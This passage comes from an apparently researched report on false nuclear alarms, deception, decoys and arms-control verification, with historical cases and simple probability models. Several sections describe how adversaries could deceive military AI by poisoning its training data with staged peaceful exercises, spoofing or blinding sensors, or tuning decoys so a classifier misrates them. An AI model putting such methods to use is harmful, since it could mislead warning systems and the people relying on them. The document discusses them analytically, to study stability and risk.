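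Podvig thinks popular accounts exaggerate the danger when they credit Petrov with preventing a nuclear war. In his view, senior officers would probably have recognised the alarm as false anyway, and at worst would have sent the preliminary command.

On 25 January 1995 American and Norwegian scientists launched a rocket from an island off Norway to study the northern lights. On Russian radar its speed, height and discarded stages resembled those of a Trident, an American submarine-launched missile. A single missile was worrying because a nuclear explosion high above the radars could have blinded them just before a larger attack. Norway had announced the launch, but the notice apparently never reached the radar operators. Forden and colleagues infer that Moscow was reassured because Russian satellites showed no launches from America's land-based missile fields. The rocket was also flying away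 from Russia.

President Boris Yeltsin said the next day that he had used his "nuclear briefcase" for the first time. One former CIA official called the incident the most dangerous moment of the nuclear missile age. Podvig doubts the alarm reached Yeltsin at all, and he rates the danger at 3 out of 10 in *The Rocket Launch That Didn't Start a Nuclear War With Russia* (Russia Matters, 2020).

In 1979, 1980 and 1983, and probably in 1995, people checked the alarm against a different source of evidence, and the two disagreed. To make a false warning last, a deceiver would therefore have to fool two kinds of sensor at once, for as long as officers kept checking.

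### How much an alarm proves

Officers have to weigh an alarm against how likely an attack was before it sounded. The formula for a video clip that may be fake also applies here, with *a* as the chance that the system detects a real attack, *b* as the chance of a false alarm on a day without an attack, and *p* as the chance, before any alarm, that an attack will come that day.

Suppose a warning system detects 99 per cent of attacks and gives a false alarm on one day in 10,000, or about once in 27 years. In quiet times, when the daily chance of an attack might be one in a million, a million days would produce roughly 100 false alarms and one real one, so about 1 per cent of alarms would be real. In a severe crisis, when the daily chance might be one in a thousand, about 91 per cent would be real.

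| Chance of an attack that day | Alarm is real, with one false alarm in 10,000 days | Alarm is real, with one false alarm in 100 days |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1% | 0.01% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 91% | 9% |
| 1 in 100 | 99% | 50% |

The last column shows what spoofing could do. If an opponent's false signals raise the false-alarm rate to one day in 100, an alarm in the severe crisis is real only 9 per cent of the time. Leaders who don't know about the spoofing will still believe the figure is 91 per cent, because they measured the false-alarm rate in peacetime, when nobody was trying to deceive the system. In a crisis, that measured rate may be a hundred times too low.

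These inputs are invented, and the false-alarm rate of one in 10,000 is generous to the warning system. The four American threat assessment conferences took place over about 18 months, an average of one every 137 days. If each counted as a false alarm, and the system detected 99 per cent of attacks, an alarm in the severe crisis would be real only 12 per cent of the time. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) also cites a count of 1,152 moderately serious alarms in the United States between 1977 and 1984, nearly three a week.

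A second sensor can greatly change the probability of a real attack. Suppose a radar has the same error rates as the satellites and makes its mistakes independently. If the radar shows nothing when it should have detected the missiles by now, the probability falls from 91 to 9 per cent. If it also raises an alarm, then even in quiet times the probability rises from 1 to 99 per cent. But if one false input caused both alarms, the second adds nothing and the probability stays at 1 per cent. The result therefore depends on whether the sensors are independent, which is hard to establish in a few minutes.

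### Ignoring a true alarm

Operators who get too many false alarms can demand stronger evidence before they raise an alarm, but they will then miss more attacks. Suppose the system with one false alarm in 100 days becomes strict enough to bring the rate back to one in 10,000, but now detects only 60 per cent of attacks instead of 99 per cent. Alarms in the severe crisis become more reliable, with 86 per cent of them real, but the system misses four attacks in ten. An opponent planning a real attack might therefore gain from causing false alarms, even if nobody believes them.

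In 1973 Egypt disguised its preparations for an attack on Israel as a military exercise. It had repeatedly massed troops along the Suez Canal for exercises and then withdrawn them. That spring, Israel responded to signs of war with a costly partial mobilisation, and no attack came. When Egyptian forces massed again in early October, Egypt called it another exercise and publicly released some reservists. Israeli intelligence officers knew about the troops and bridging equipment, but most thought war unlikely. Egypt and Syria attacked on 6 October, and Israel ordered a full mobilisation only that morning.

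The Israeli officers' reasoning had some basis in probability theory. Laplace's rule of succession estimates the chance that the next event will differ from all those before it as 1/(*n* + 2), where *n* is the number of earlier events. After one harmless build-up, the estimated chance that the next leads to war is one in three. After 20, it is one in 22, or about 4.5 per cent. But the rule assumes that nobody is choosing the order of events, and Egypt decided which build-up would lead to war.

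The exercises were only part of the explanation. Israeli intelligence also believed that Egypt would not go to war until it had weapons that could strike deep inside Israel, so the exercise story reinforced what its officers already believed, in line with Magruder's principle. Historians can't separate the effect of the exercises from the effect of that belief, and some of the earlier build-ups may have been real preparations that Egypt's leaders abandoned.

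Ten years later Soviet leaders were so worried about missing an attack that they risked a false alarm. Documents published in 2018 by the National Security Archive show that from 1981 the main objective of the KGB, the Soviet intelligence service, was not to miss preparations for a nuclear strike. In the autumn of 1983 some senior Soviet officials feared that a NATO exercise was cover for such a strike. A state that is determined not to be surprised, as Israel was in 1973, can treat an ordinary exercise as a reason to prepare for war.

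False data could also hide an attack by keeping the staff busy. After the 1980 false alarms, Hart and Goldwater praised the officers for recognising the errors but noted an air of confusion while everyone looked for the source. They asked whether the same officers could have dealt with a real attack that began with stray and erroneous data.

### Where machine learning enters, and where false inputs could

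Machine learning can help classify launches, combine reports from different sensors, and judge whether an opponent is preparing to attack. Participants in workshops held by the Federation of American Scientists (2025), a research organisation, broadly agreed that AI was already part of nuclear command systems, mainly in early warning and signals processing. *On the Precipice* (Hays, 2026) quotes the head of U.S. Strategic Command as promising in 2025 that a human would remain "in the loop" for all actions critical to a president's decision on nuclear weapons. That promise does not limit how much of the evidence software sorts before a person sees it.

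A neural network trained to classify launches using many examples of clouds, fires and sunlight might have rejected the false signals of 1983, but it could also fail in unfamiliar conditions, as the Soviet software did. Missile tests supply real recordings of single launches, but developers would have to simulate a large nuclear attack because nobody has ever recorded one. Kunertova (2026) similarly writes in *How NATO can integrate AI to prevail in future algorithmic warfare* that military AI in general mostly learns from synthetic data or earlier wars. An opponent could look for signals that such a network misclassifies. But imitating or disguising a rocket's exhaust is much harder than printing a pattern on cloth, and there is no public evidence that anyone has fooled a warning satellite this way.

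Sensor fusion software could catch more errors by comparing every source at once, but it could also hide the kind of disagreement between sources that exposed earlier alarms as false. In June 1980, officers could see that the false missiles appeared only in the data NORAD had processed and not in the direct sensor feeds. If a program had merged the two into one threat score, the officers would have had less evidence that the warning was false. After the incident, Strategic Air Command told its duty officers to compare the direct data with NORAD's under most conditions before alerting the bombers. A fused system could keep that safeguard by showing each sensor's report beside the combined result.

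Software that judges whether an opponent is preparing to attack is probably the easiest to deceive. It would rely on signs such as vehicle movements, radio traffic and activity at bases, which armies already know how to fake. It would also learn from the opponent's past behaviour, so a state could corrupt its training data without hacking, by holding many exercises that end peacefully. A model trained on Egypt's behaviour up to September 1973 would probably have made the same mistake as the Israeli officers.

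Kunertova lists other routes in general terms, including poisoned training data, spoofed or blinded sensors, and floods of information that fits no pattern. Experts Kunertova's team consulted rated blinding sensors among the most likely attacks on military AI. They considered people more vulnerable than data or algorithms, because people fall for phishing, have biases and lose skills they no longer practise. Kunertova also warns that interference may be hard to tell from an ordinary failure. In a crisis, a state whose warning software broke down by accident might suspect an attacker had disabled it.

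More reliable software could make operators easier to deceive. Podvig argues that Soviet operators handled false alarms well partly because they knew their equipment was unreliable. If AI removed most ordinary errors, operators would have good reason to trust the remaining alarms, and would be less prepared for one that an opponent had caused.

### Sensors that serve both nuclear and conventional war

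A nuclear-armed opponent has little reason to fake a large nuclear attack, since the victim might respond with real missiles. A false warning is more likely to come from deception meant for a conventional war, because some sensors are used for both conventional and nuclear warning. America's infrared satellites, built to watch for Soviet nuclear missiles, reportedly detected all the Scuds that Iraq launched in 1991, according to Forden and colleagues. An infrared satellite can detect a missile launch, but not whether the warhead is nuclear.

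An army that wants its conventional missiles to get through has a reason to blind, spoof or overload the satellites and radars that would detect them. Its opponent may see this as an attempt to disable its warning of a nuclear attack, which it would expect just before a nuclear strike. Russian officers had that worry about a single research rocket in 1995, when no war was under way. In May 2024 Ukrainian drones damaged a Russian early-warning radar at Armavir, near the Black Sea. Ukraine was fighting a conventional war and has no nuclear weapons, but the radar was part of the network that would warn Moscow of a nuclear attack. Russia did not respond with nuclear weapons, though one case can't show how it would react if the attacker were the United States.

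Linking conventional and nuclear command networks would give false data more ways to spread. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) notes that the Pentagon's strategy for connecting the sensors and commanders of all its forces, with AI to interpret the data, includes integrating nuclear command and control. Sharing more data could help officers recognise a false alarm by giving them more sources to check. But a decoy's false signature could also pass from a battlefield picture into an assessment of nuclear danger, and the people reading the assessment might not know where the signature came from.

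### When warning is faster than understanding

Leaders can receive an accurate warning and still not know what the opponent intends. In the RSIS commentary *AI and Military Decision-Making* (June 2026), Dennis Phua gives the example of China's exercises around Taiwan in May 2024. Governments could see the ships and aircraft, but not whether they were a political signal, an attempt at coercion or preparation for war. AI can speed up detection much more than the interpretation of motives. Phua worries that leaders will take precautions before they understand the opponent's motives, such as moving forces or raising alert levels, and that the opponent will read those precautions as hostile.

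Two states can increase each other's fear of attack by reacting to each other's alerts. Suppose each thinks there is a 1 per cent chance that the other is about to attack, and believes that a state planning an attack is four times as likely to raise its alert level as one that is not. If one raises its alert as a precaution, the other's estimate rises to about 4 per cent, and it raises its own alert in reply. After each has seen the other do this three times, both estimates are about 39 per cent, although neither has learned anything about the other's plans. Each has mistaken reactions to its own alerts for independent evidence. Warning software would make the same mistake if its designers did not include its own side's actions in its data.

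The American false alarms of 1979 and 1980 came close to testing whether Soviet officers would respond to an American alert with one of their own. When reporters asked Pentagon officials about this risk, one could only hope that Soviet safeguards were as good as America's. During the June 1980 alarm, an airborne command post in the Pacific took off because the alert procedure was still running, even though NORAD's commander had already confirmed that there was no threat.

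Phua suggests asking four questions before acting on an AI warning: whether the opponent can see the response, whether leaders can reverse it, whether it creates commitments that are hard to undo, and whether it closes off other options. Starting a bomber's engines does better on these questions than launching it. The questions are sensible but untested, and Phua accepts that delay can be the greater danger.

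Generative models may add a different pressure by producing "synthetic foresight", meaning detailed and convincing predictions of what an opponent will do next. Planners who repeatedly see the same unlikely path to nuclear war simulated may come to find it normal, and a program may assign a definite meaning to a move that was meant to be ambiguous. When Iran fired missiles at an American base in Qatar in June 2025, it took care to avoid casualties, and officials in Washington recognised the restraint. A program that counted only missiles and targets could have classified the strike as a serious escalation.

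The evidence so far is mixed and comes mostly from theory and war games. The Carnegie Endowment, an American research institute, hosted a simulated Taiwan crisis in 2024 in which AI advice slowed leaders down because they stopped to question the reasoning behind it. During a recent crisis between India and Pakistan, analysts reportedly used software to interpret activity at Pakistani bases, which reduced the risk that someone would mistake routine movements for nuclear preparations.

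## Does better deception make a first strike more or less tempting?

Better deception can make a first strike more or less tempting, depending mainly on what the deceiver hides. Decoys that conceal which sites hold real launchers leave an attacker with less to gain by striking first. Hiding the size of a force, or its preparations for war, can make a rival more afraid that an attack is coming. Both the gain from striking first and the fear of attack matter in Schelling's theory, and a state's concealment can reduce the gain while adding to the fear.

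### How decoys protect a force

Suppose an attacker has 100 warheads, each with an 80 per cent chance of destroying its target, and the defender has 20 launchers in known places. The attacker can send five warheads at each launcher. A launcher survives only if all five fail, which has about a 1 in 3,000 chance (0.2<sup>5</sup>), so the strike almost certainly destroys all 20.

Now suppose the defender adds 80 decoys that the attacker can't tell from launchers. The attacker has one warhead for each of the 100 sites, and on average four launchers survive. With 180 decoys, the attacker can cover only half the sites. Ten launchers escape attack and two of the other ten survive it, leaving 12. When there are at least as many sites as warheads, the average number of survivors is

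$$N\left(1 - \frac{k\,W}{N + D}\right)$$

- *N* is the number of launchers and *D* the number of decoys.
- *W* is the number of warheads.
- *k* is the chance that a warhead destroys its target.

| Decoys | Warheads per site | Launchers that survive, on average | Chance of destroying all 20 | Fear of attack at which striking first looks better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 0.006 | 99% | 0.03% |
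| 30 | 2 | 0.8 | 44% | 4% |
| 80 | 1 | 4 | 1% | 20% |
| 180 | 1 for half the sites | 12 | almost none | 60% |

The last column follows the earlier example, in which a state expects to lose 100 units if its opponent strikes first. If 20 launchers do 100 units of damage, each surviving launcher does 5. With 80 decoys, a first strike leaves four launchers and costs the attacker 20 units in retaliation. For a first strike to reduce their expected losses, the attacker's leaders would have to believe there was more than a 20 per cent chance that the defender was about to attack.

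These thresholds count only the damage from retaliation and assume that each launcher does equal harm. One warhead on a capital city could do far more than a twentieth of the damage that 20 warheads could, so a few surviving launchers may deter an attack better than the table suggests. Geist relies on this kind of protection when he argues, in Lonergan's summary, that a fog-of-war machine could allow nuclear deterrence to hold.

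The attacker can recover much of its advantage. If it doubles its arsenal to 200 warheads, fewer than one launcher survives on average, even with 80 decoys. If it keeps 100 warheads but learns to recognise half the decoys, fewer than two survive. The outcome therefore depends on whether searchers can tell decoys from real launchers, which is still unsettled.

### Hiding the MX missile

The United States came close to building a system of this kind for its MX missile, which was to carry ten warheads. By the late 1970s, Soviet missiles were becoming accurate enough to threaten American missiles in their silos. In September 1979 President Jimmy Carter announced a "shell game", as Medalia (1981) calls it in *MX Intercontinental Ballistic Missile Program*. The Air Force would move 200 missiles at random among 4,600 shelters in Nevada and Utah, with the empty shelters serving as decoys. According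 to Sevin (2019), in *The MX/Peacekeeper and SICBM*, the shelters would have stood about a mile apart so that one warhead could not destroy two.

A few months earlier, Soule and Davison (1979) had analysed a larger version with 310 missiles and 5,500 shelters for the Congressional Budget Office, in *The MX Missile and Multiple Protective Structure Basing*. They assumed that the Soviet Union would have 5,928 warheads on its multiple-warhead missiles and would need 1,488 of them for American silos. They expected 85 per cent of the remaining 4,440 to work and 98 per cent of those to destroy a shelter. About 1,800 shelters, a third of the total, would survive, along with about 100 missiles carrying 1,000 warheads. The system would cost $34.7 billion in 1980 dollars, including 12.5 years of operation.

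A half-built system of 2,500 shelters would have saved only about 150 warheads, because the Soviet Union had enough warheads to attack every shelter. The number of surviving weapons rises quickly only once shelters outnumber the attacking warheads. In the smaller example, too, the first 30 decoys save less than one launcher, while the next 50 save about three more.

The Soviet Union could also have built more warheads. Soule and Davison estimated that keeping 1,000 American warheads safe would cost $48 billion against 15,000 Soviet warheads and $63 billion against 23,000. A treaty that held the Soviet force to about 3,900 would have cut the cost to $27 billion. The GAO, Congress's auditor, similarly concluded in 1981 that without limits on Soviet warheads, the missiles' survival might require a larger system, missile defences or both.

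Soviet intelligence might instead have worked out which shelters were empty. By Soule and Davison's figures, identifying 1,000 empty shelters would have reduced the surviving missiles from about 100 to about 55, because the same warheads would have covered more of the remaining sites. They also warned that each shelter whose contents the Soviet Union knew could help it estimate what was in the others.

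Shelters would have made missile defence more efficient. Only one shelter in 23 would hold a missile, and Medalia explains that a short-range defence could ignore any warhead not heading for an occupied shelter. Suppose each of the 200 missiles had one interceptor that reliably stopped one warhead. The attacker would not know which shelters were defended, so 200 interceptors would force it to add 4,600 warheads, a second one for every shelter. But the United States would have had to renegotiate or abandon its treaty with the Soviet Union banning mobile missile defences.

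President Ronald Reagan rejected the shelters in October 1981. Sevin lists doubts about keeping the missiles' locations secret and outguessing the Soviet threat, as well as environmental effects. Cost was also a problem, and the Christian Science Monitor's *High price tag could scuttle current MX basing plan* reported a new Congressional Budget Office estimate of up to $106 billion. Reagan proposed hardened silos as a stopgap, but critics objected that every silo would hold a missile, leaving no decoys to draw warheads away. The Air Force eventually deployed 50 MX missiles in existing silos.

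Nobody built the shelters, so no opponent ever tested whether the Air Force could hide 200 large missiles for years. The hard part would have been making each empty shelter look and sound like a full one, and press on the ground with the same weight, through every delivery and maintenance visit. AI might help with that, but it would also help an opponent search years of records for small differences.

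### Decoys that travel with the warhead

Decoys can also help weapons that survive a first strike get past the attacker's defences. A missile can release light decoys alongside its warhead above the atmosphere. With no air to slow them, a metal-coated balloon and a heavy warhead follow the same path. The air separates them as they descend, but by then the defence has little time left to act. Heavier decoys stay convincing for longer, but they take up weight that the missile could use for another warhead.

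Suppose four launchers survive an attack and each fires a missile with one warhead at an opponent with ten interceptors that each succeed 80 per cent of the time. Without decoys, about 0.1 warheads get through on average. If each missile also carries nine convincing decoys, the ten interceptors face 40 objects, and the average rises to about 3.2.

A missile defence that could never stop a full attack might still stop the few missiles left after a first strike. *The CBO's Missile Defense* (Forden and Hall, 2000) assessed an American system designed for a relatively small number of missiles, which could come from an accidental launch, an attack by a small nuclear power or the remains of a larger force. Missile-borne decoys make such a defence unreliable, and so make a first strike less tempting. But they can make a first strike more tempting if the defender uses interceptors to protect its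 launchers, because the attacker's missiles can carry decoys to exhaust those interceptors.

### What a rival fears when it cannot see

A state may hide its forces only to protect them, but its rival has to consider that the hidden forces could be used to attack. For example, a state with 20 exposed launchers might count 20 warheads on the other side. If those are the rival's whole force, an average of four launchers would survive an attack. If the rival has hidden another 40 warheads, fewer than one would. A cautious planner who cannot rule out the extra 40 will prepare for them, even if they do not exist.

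The MX planners faced the same question, because the arms agreements of the time did not stop either superpower from storing missiles beyond those in its silos. Soule and Davison calculated that insuring against 4,500 unseen Soviet warheads could mean doubling the number of shelters to 11,000, at an extra cost of up to $14 billion. Such spending mainly damages arms-race stability, but it also affects a crisis when leaders act on the worst-case assumptions behind it.

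Geist and Blumenthal think better deception will produce "a more jittery world". They expect states to feel insecure when they know they can't tell what an enemy is hiding, even if their surveillance works well. Such states would stay more alert, spend more and wear out their forces by keeping them ready. Lonergan adds that opacity makes it harder to judge an opponent's capabilities, its intentions and the credibility of its threats.

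A state can also mislead a rival about how well it can find the rival's launchers. RAND (2020) lists perceived AI capabilities among the things that affect deterrence, "whether they exist or not". A government might exaggerate its AI surveillance to look strong, but a rival that believed the claim and concluded that its launchers were no longer safe would have more reason to fire them early in a crisis.

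Deception can disguise preparations for an attack, as Egypt's exercises did in 1973, so seeing no preparations becomes less reassuring. Suppose leaders in a severe crisis put the chance of an imminent attack at 20 per cent, and their intelligence services see no preparations. If those services would notice real preparations nine times in ten, the estimate should fall to about 2 per cent. If the rival's deception means they would notice only three times in ten, it should fall only to about 15 per cent. For a state facing the rival with 30 decoys in the first table, the threshold for striking is 4 per cent, so it would wait in the first case and strike in the second.

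Concealment is most alarming when a state begins it during a crisis. Driving launchers out of their garrisons, switching on decoys and silencing radios make a force harder to destroy, but a state planning to attack would do the same things. The physicist Art Hobson compared ways of basing American and Soviet missiles and found mobile missiles stable if they were spread at random over large areas. They were not stable if bunched at known garrisons, where as few as one to three submarines could threaten 500 warheads at short notice. A state that relies on garrisons must therefore scatter its missiles in a crisis, when its rival is most likely to interpret the movement as mobilisation. Dispersing missiles routinely avoids sending that signal, but it costs more and exposes the weapons to accidents.

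A deceiver may also trust its own deception too much. A state that believes its 80 decoys are perfect expects four launchers to survive an attack, and may take risks in a crisis on that basis. If the rival has secretly learned to recognise the decoys, it can destroy all 20 launchers. If the state learns of this during the crisis, its leaders would have to decide within hours whether to fire launchers they had thought were safe.

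### Confidence and the pressure to automate

A state that doubts its launchers would survive a first strike may try to guarantee retaliation by acting faster, and software can help. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (2026), Michael Horowitz, a political scientist who worked on emerging military technology at the Pentagon from 2022 to 2024, argues that how states use AI in their nuclear forces will depend fundamentally on this doubt. He expects states with more confidence in their second-strike forces to be less likely to use AI in ways that could escalate a war at machine speed.

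The argument starts from the premise that leaders normally want to control any use of nuclear weapons, and that officers distrust systems they cannot test fully, such as software for detecting a nuclear attack. A state that is sure it could retaliate after an attack can let people check a warning, so it has little reason to accept an unreliable machine. A state that fears losing its weapons or its leaders within minutes may accept the risk. It might automate its warning system, launch on warning, or give commanders authority in advance to fire. Horowitz suggests that North Korea, or even Pakistan, could find automation more tempting than the United States does.

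If this is right, decoys that protect a weak state's launchers also reduce its reasons to automate its response. Besides the risk of accidents, automation would let an opponent's false signals lead more directly to a launch. Horowitz also doubts that AI will soon make mobile launchers easy to destroy, since an attacker would have to track all of them at once and hit them before they moved.

Horowitz acknowledges that there is no empirical evidence yet to settle the matter, since states have barely begun to put modern AI into their nuclear forces. Russia has one of the world's two largest nuclear arsenals, yet it has pursued Poseidon, an uncrewed underwater vehicle meant to carry a nuclear weapon. Horowitz attributes Russia's interest in such systems to its weak conventional forces, which may make it rely on nuclear weapons earlier in a war. Horowitz also expects autocrats who distrust their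 own officers to be more willing to automate. Better decoys would do little to change either motive.

### A war game about an unknown rival

The closest thing to an experiment on these fears is CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability*, which describes two war games from 2023. The 29 players, each with at least ten years' experience in national security, advised a fictional nuclear power, Green State, whose ally was in a dispute with a nuclear rival, Purple State. Both states had second-strike forces. CSIS randomly assigned the players to two groups and gave them identical briefings, except that it told only one group how far Purple State had adopted AI.

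The players didn't know that the organisers had scripted Purple State's moves to become steadily more aggressive. In the first round, the players chose three responses to a crisis from a list of 24. In the second round, Purple State attacked two bases in the allied country and killed four Green State advisers. In the third, it struck widely with conventional weapons, hitting Green State's intelligence satellites and major early-warning radars, and threatened to use nuclear weapons.

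CSIS found no observable effect on strategy. Both groups combined diplomacy with other kinds of pressure, and there was no statistically significant difference in how harsh their first responses were, which parts of Purple State's military network they attacked, or how likely they thought nuclear escalation was. The games compared players who knew the level of a rival's AI with players who did not. CSIS sometimes describes the result as a finding about the level itself, but the games did not compare a rival with advanced AI and one without.

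That makes the games more relevant to deception that increases ambiguity. In the first round, players who did not know the rival's capabilities made more mid-level moves to test the rival (60 per cent of their choices, against 36 per cent in the other group) and fewer of the mildest ones. In the third round they chose a harder conventional attack than the other group did, a statistically significant difference. Some argued that they had to "escalate to de-escalate" to make up for what they did not know.

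The evidence is thin, however. With about 15 players in each group, a statistical test will usually miss all but very large differences, so the lack of a significant effect does not show that there was none. The one significant result could also be due to chance, since CSIS reports at least six comparisons. Six independent tests, each with a 5 per cent chance of a false positive, would have about a one-in-four chance of producing at least one (1 − 0.95<sup>6</sup>). Neither group faced a rival that was deceiving it, either. Both knew that Green State could retaliate after a nuclear attack, so the games left out the fear that would make a first strike most tempting.

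In discussion, players who knew the rival's level of AI talked about spoofing the software that advised its leaders. They hoped to gain an advantage and slow the crisis down without bombing data centres, which might share sites with civilian power and telephone networks. Other players worried that cutting the rival's communications would leave its software working from old data and giving worse advice. Feeding it false data could also make its advice worse. Players in both groups wanted to send more surveillance aircraft and sensors to the region, but feared that Purple State's software would mistake this precaution for escalation.

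### Who hides what, and who knows

Decoys improve stability most when both sides have them. Suppose two states each have 20 launchers and 100 warheads, but only one has 180 decoys. The state without decoys has little to gain from striking first, because 12 of its rival's launchers would survive. But the rival could destroy nearly all of that state's launchers, and both governments know it. The exposed state may therefore decide to launch on warning, which makes a false alarm far more dangerous. If it also builds 180 decoys, neither side can disarm the other. Added secrecy is least useful when a state's forces are already secure, because it adds little protection and gives the rival one more thing to fear.

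Hiding the location of weapons also has a different effect from hiding their number, and the MX planners tried to hide only the location. Sevin explains that each shelter would have had roof ports through which Soviet satellites could confirm that it held no missile. The Soviet Union could have checked the number of missiles this way, and the Air Force could then have closed the ports and shuffled the missiles again. A rival that knows the total has less reason to imagine a hidden force built for attack, but still can't tell where to aim. Hiding preparations for war has no comparable benefit for stability, because a rival that can't detect them learns nothing when it sees none.

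The attacker's beliefs about the deception also matter. The next table returns to the example of 20 launchers and 100 warheads, and compares how many launchers each side expects to survive an attack with how many actually would.

| Situation | Survivors the defender expects | Survivors the attacker expects | Launchers that survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 decoys, and the attacker knows it cannot pick out the launchers | 4 | 4 | 4 |
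| 80 decoys, and the attacker has secretly learned to pick out the launchers | 4 | almost none | almost none |
| 80 decoys, and the attacker wrongly thinks it can pick out the launchers | 4 | almost none | 16 |
| No decoys, but 20 extra launchers that the attacker does not suspect | 20 | almost none | 20 |

The attacker decides based on what it expects, and it expects retaliation only in the top row. In the bottom two rows, it could attack with confidence and then suffer heavier retaliation than it would with the decoys in the top row. The figure of 16 assumes that the attacker sends five warheads at each of 20 sites that are no more likely than the others to hold a launcher, so it destroys four launchers on average and leaves the rest.

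Ambiguity-increasing deception therefore suits a nuclear force better than misleading deception. The Allies wanted the Germans to be confident and wrong about where the Normandy landings would come, but a nuclear power has good reason to keep an opponent from being confident and wrong about where its launchers are. Both sides' use of AI could make that false confidence more likely. A decoy designer might tune dummies until the opponent's software rated them more likely to be launchers than the real ones. The opponent might then trust its software, especially while the technology is new, when Horowitz expects overconfidence to be greatest.

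Decoys deter an attack only if the attacker knows they exist and doubts that it can recognise them. But telling a rival that 80 of 100 sites are false also tells its analysts what to look for. A state that fears its decoys are poor will be tempted to say nothing about them, and its rival may then count 100 real launchers and build enough warheads to target them all.

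## Can arms agreements still be verified?

Governments can still verify some things. New missile silos are large and slow to build, so satellites find them. Counting mobile launchers, or the warheads on a missile, has always depended on the other side's cooperation, and the last treaty requiring the United States and Russia to cooperate expired in February 2026. Better deception makes this counting harder, because deception is more difficult to detect in satellite images than in an on-site inspection.

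### How one state checks another

The basic tools of verification are national technical means, a state's own satellites and other remote sensors. The Congressional Research Service's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control* notes that the United States and Russia collect most of the information they need about each other's compliance this way. Since the 1980s their treaties have also required them to exchange data, send notifications and admit inspectors.

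New START, which the two countries signed in 2010, combined all of these. It limited each side to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads, 700 deployed long-range missiles and bombers, and 800 launchers and bombers in total. The treaty's text, in NTI's *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Russian Federation*, provides for a shared database of these weapons and notifications whenever the data change. Each missile and bomber also had a unique identifier, a serial number that inspectors could check against the database.

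Suppose a state secretly builds ten missiles above its limit. If it leaves them unnumbered, an inspector who finds one knows that it is illegal. If it copies the numbers of ten declared missiles, it must ensure that nobody ever sees the same number in two places. The state can best hide the extra missiles at an undeclared site, which only satellites or spies are likely to find.

Each side could make up to 18 inspections a year. At a missile base, inspectors chose a missile and counted the warheads on it. They could also visit storage depots, repair plants and sites that the other side said it no longer used for these weapons.

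The negotiators deliberately made this system simpler and cheaper than the one in START, the 1991 treaty before it, and some critics thought it too weak. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative American research institute, argued in *New START* that the new rules should have been at least as comprehensive as the old. START had banned any practice that denied full access to telemetry, the data a missile transmits during a test flight, whereas New START left the exchange of telemetry to mutual agreement.

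### Rules against concealment

In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed an Interim Agreement that froze the number of missile launchers each had. Each side promised not to interfere with the other's national technical means and "not to use deliberate concealment measures which impede verification" (text reprinted in Aerospace Corporation, 2021). The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of the same year contained the same two promises.

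New START repeated both but dropped the word "deliberate", which left less room to claim that a violation was accidental. It exempted "cover or concealment practices at ICBM bases" (ICBMs are long-range land-based missiles) and shelters that protect weapons from the weather.

The exceptions were needed because a roof that keeps out snow can also block a satellite's view. In the 1970s the Soviet Union complained about shelters the United States had put over Minuteman missile silos during construction work. The United States said the shelters were there to protect against the weather, and later made them smaller.

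China, which is not bound by any such treaty, has covered silos under construction with inflatable domes like those used over tennis courts in winter. An analyst writing for the Carnegie Corporation, an American foundation, says the domes both protected the silos from the desert climate and hid them from satellites. But the domes were distinctive and looked the same at every site. After one researcher found the first site, others used the domes to find three more fields within a month, with room for 320 new silos.

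Satellites are better at finding a building than at establishing what it is for. In 1983 American satellites found a huge Soviet radar near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia, where the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty did not allow an early-warning radar. Soviet officials said it was for tracking objects in space and admitted the violation only in 1989.

New START's article on concealment does not mention decoys. A field of dummy launchers would arguably have broken the article's ban, because it would have made the real launchers harder to count. The two sides would have had to settle the question in the Bilateral Consultative Commission, the treaty's body for disputes.

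### Letting a rival count but not aim

Decoys that protect a retaliatory force also make it hard to verify how many weapons the force has. Suppose a treaty allows 100 launchers, and a satellite photographs 200 vehicles that all look like launchers. The owner says that half are dummies, which would put it within the limit, but the photograph cannot confirm this. If only 50 are dummies, the owner has 150 launchers, 50 per cent more than the treaty allows.

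Past treaties let states hide where a missile was at a given moment, but not how many missiles they had. Under New START, a state could base deployed land-based launchers only at declared ICBM bases and keep spare launchers only at listed kinds of site, such as repair plants. It could not leave a spare missile in transit between sites for more than 30 days. A launcher in an undeclared warehouse was therefore a violation, wherever its missile was.

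The treaty also covered missiles stored in launch canisters, the sealed tubes in which many of them travel. It counted a canister as containing a missile from the time the canister left the loading plant until the missile was launched or removed for elimination. A state therefore could not dismiss a suspicious canister as empty, although canisters holding training models did not count.

START had gone further by letting each side ask the other, up to seven times a year, to display some of its mobile launchers or bombers in the open, where satellites could photograph them. The roof ports in the MX plan would have served the same purpose. A display like this does little to help an attacker, because the launchers can drive off afterwards.

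Geist and Blumenthal doubt that such openness will reassure anyone in future. They argue that even if both sides sincerely try to build trust, neither will be able to rule out that the other is showing it "the high-tech equivalent of a Potemkin village". This is a good objection to displays that the owner arranges, but it applies less to inspections in which the visitors choose the site and the missile, because the host would have to prepare a false front everywhere.

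### What has held since New START expired

Much of the verification under New START had stopped years before the treaty ended. According to *Nukes Without Limits?*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, the United States and Russia made 18 inspection visits a year until the COVID-19 pandemic. The visits never resumed, and Russia suspended its participation in the treaty in 2023. *After New START* (2026), on Military.com, reports that American officials still judged Russia to be within the limits when the treaty expired.

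New START expired on 5 February 2026. In September 2025, President Vladimir Putin had offered to keep to its central limits for another year, though the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* notes that the offer did not include verification. President Trump called it a good idea, but the United States had not formally replied when the treaty expired, according to *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty* (Liang, 2026). Six days later, the Russian foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, said that Russia would respect the limits only as long as the United States did.

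Trump has since turned the offer down, and there are no negotiations with Russia or China, according to the Arms Control Association's December editorial, *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026). On 19 November, the American, Chinese and Russian presidents met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reports that they set no timetable. In a small change, President Xi Jinping's statement did not repeat China's usual demand that the United States and Russia make deep cuts first, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026).

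Little verification remains between the United States and Russia. They still notify each other of missile launches, and each still has its satellites. But New START's ban on interfering with those satellites has lapsed, and CFR warns that analysts could now take interference with a warning satellite as a sign of attack.

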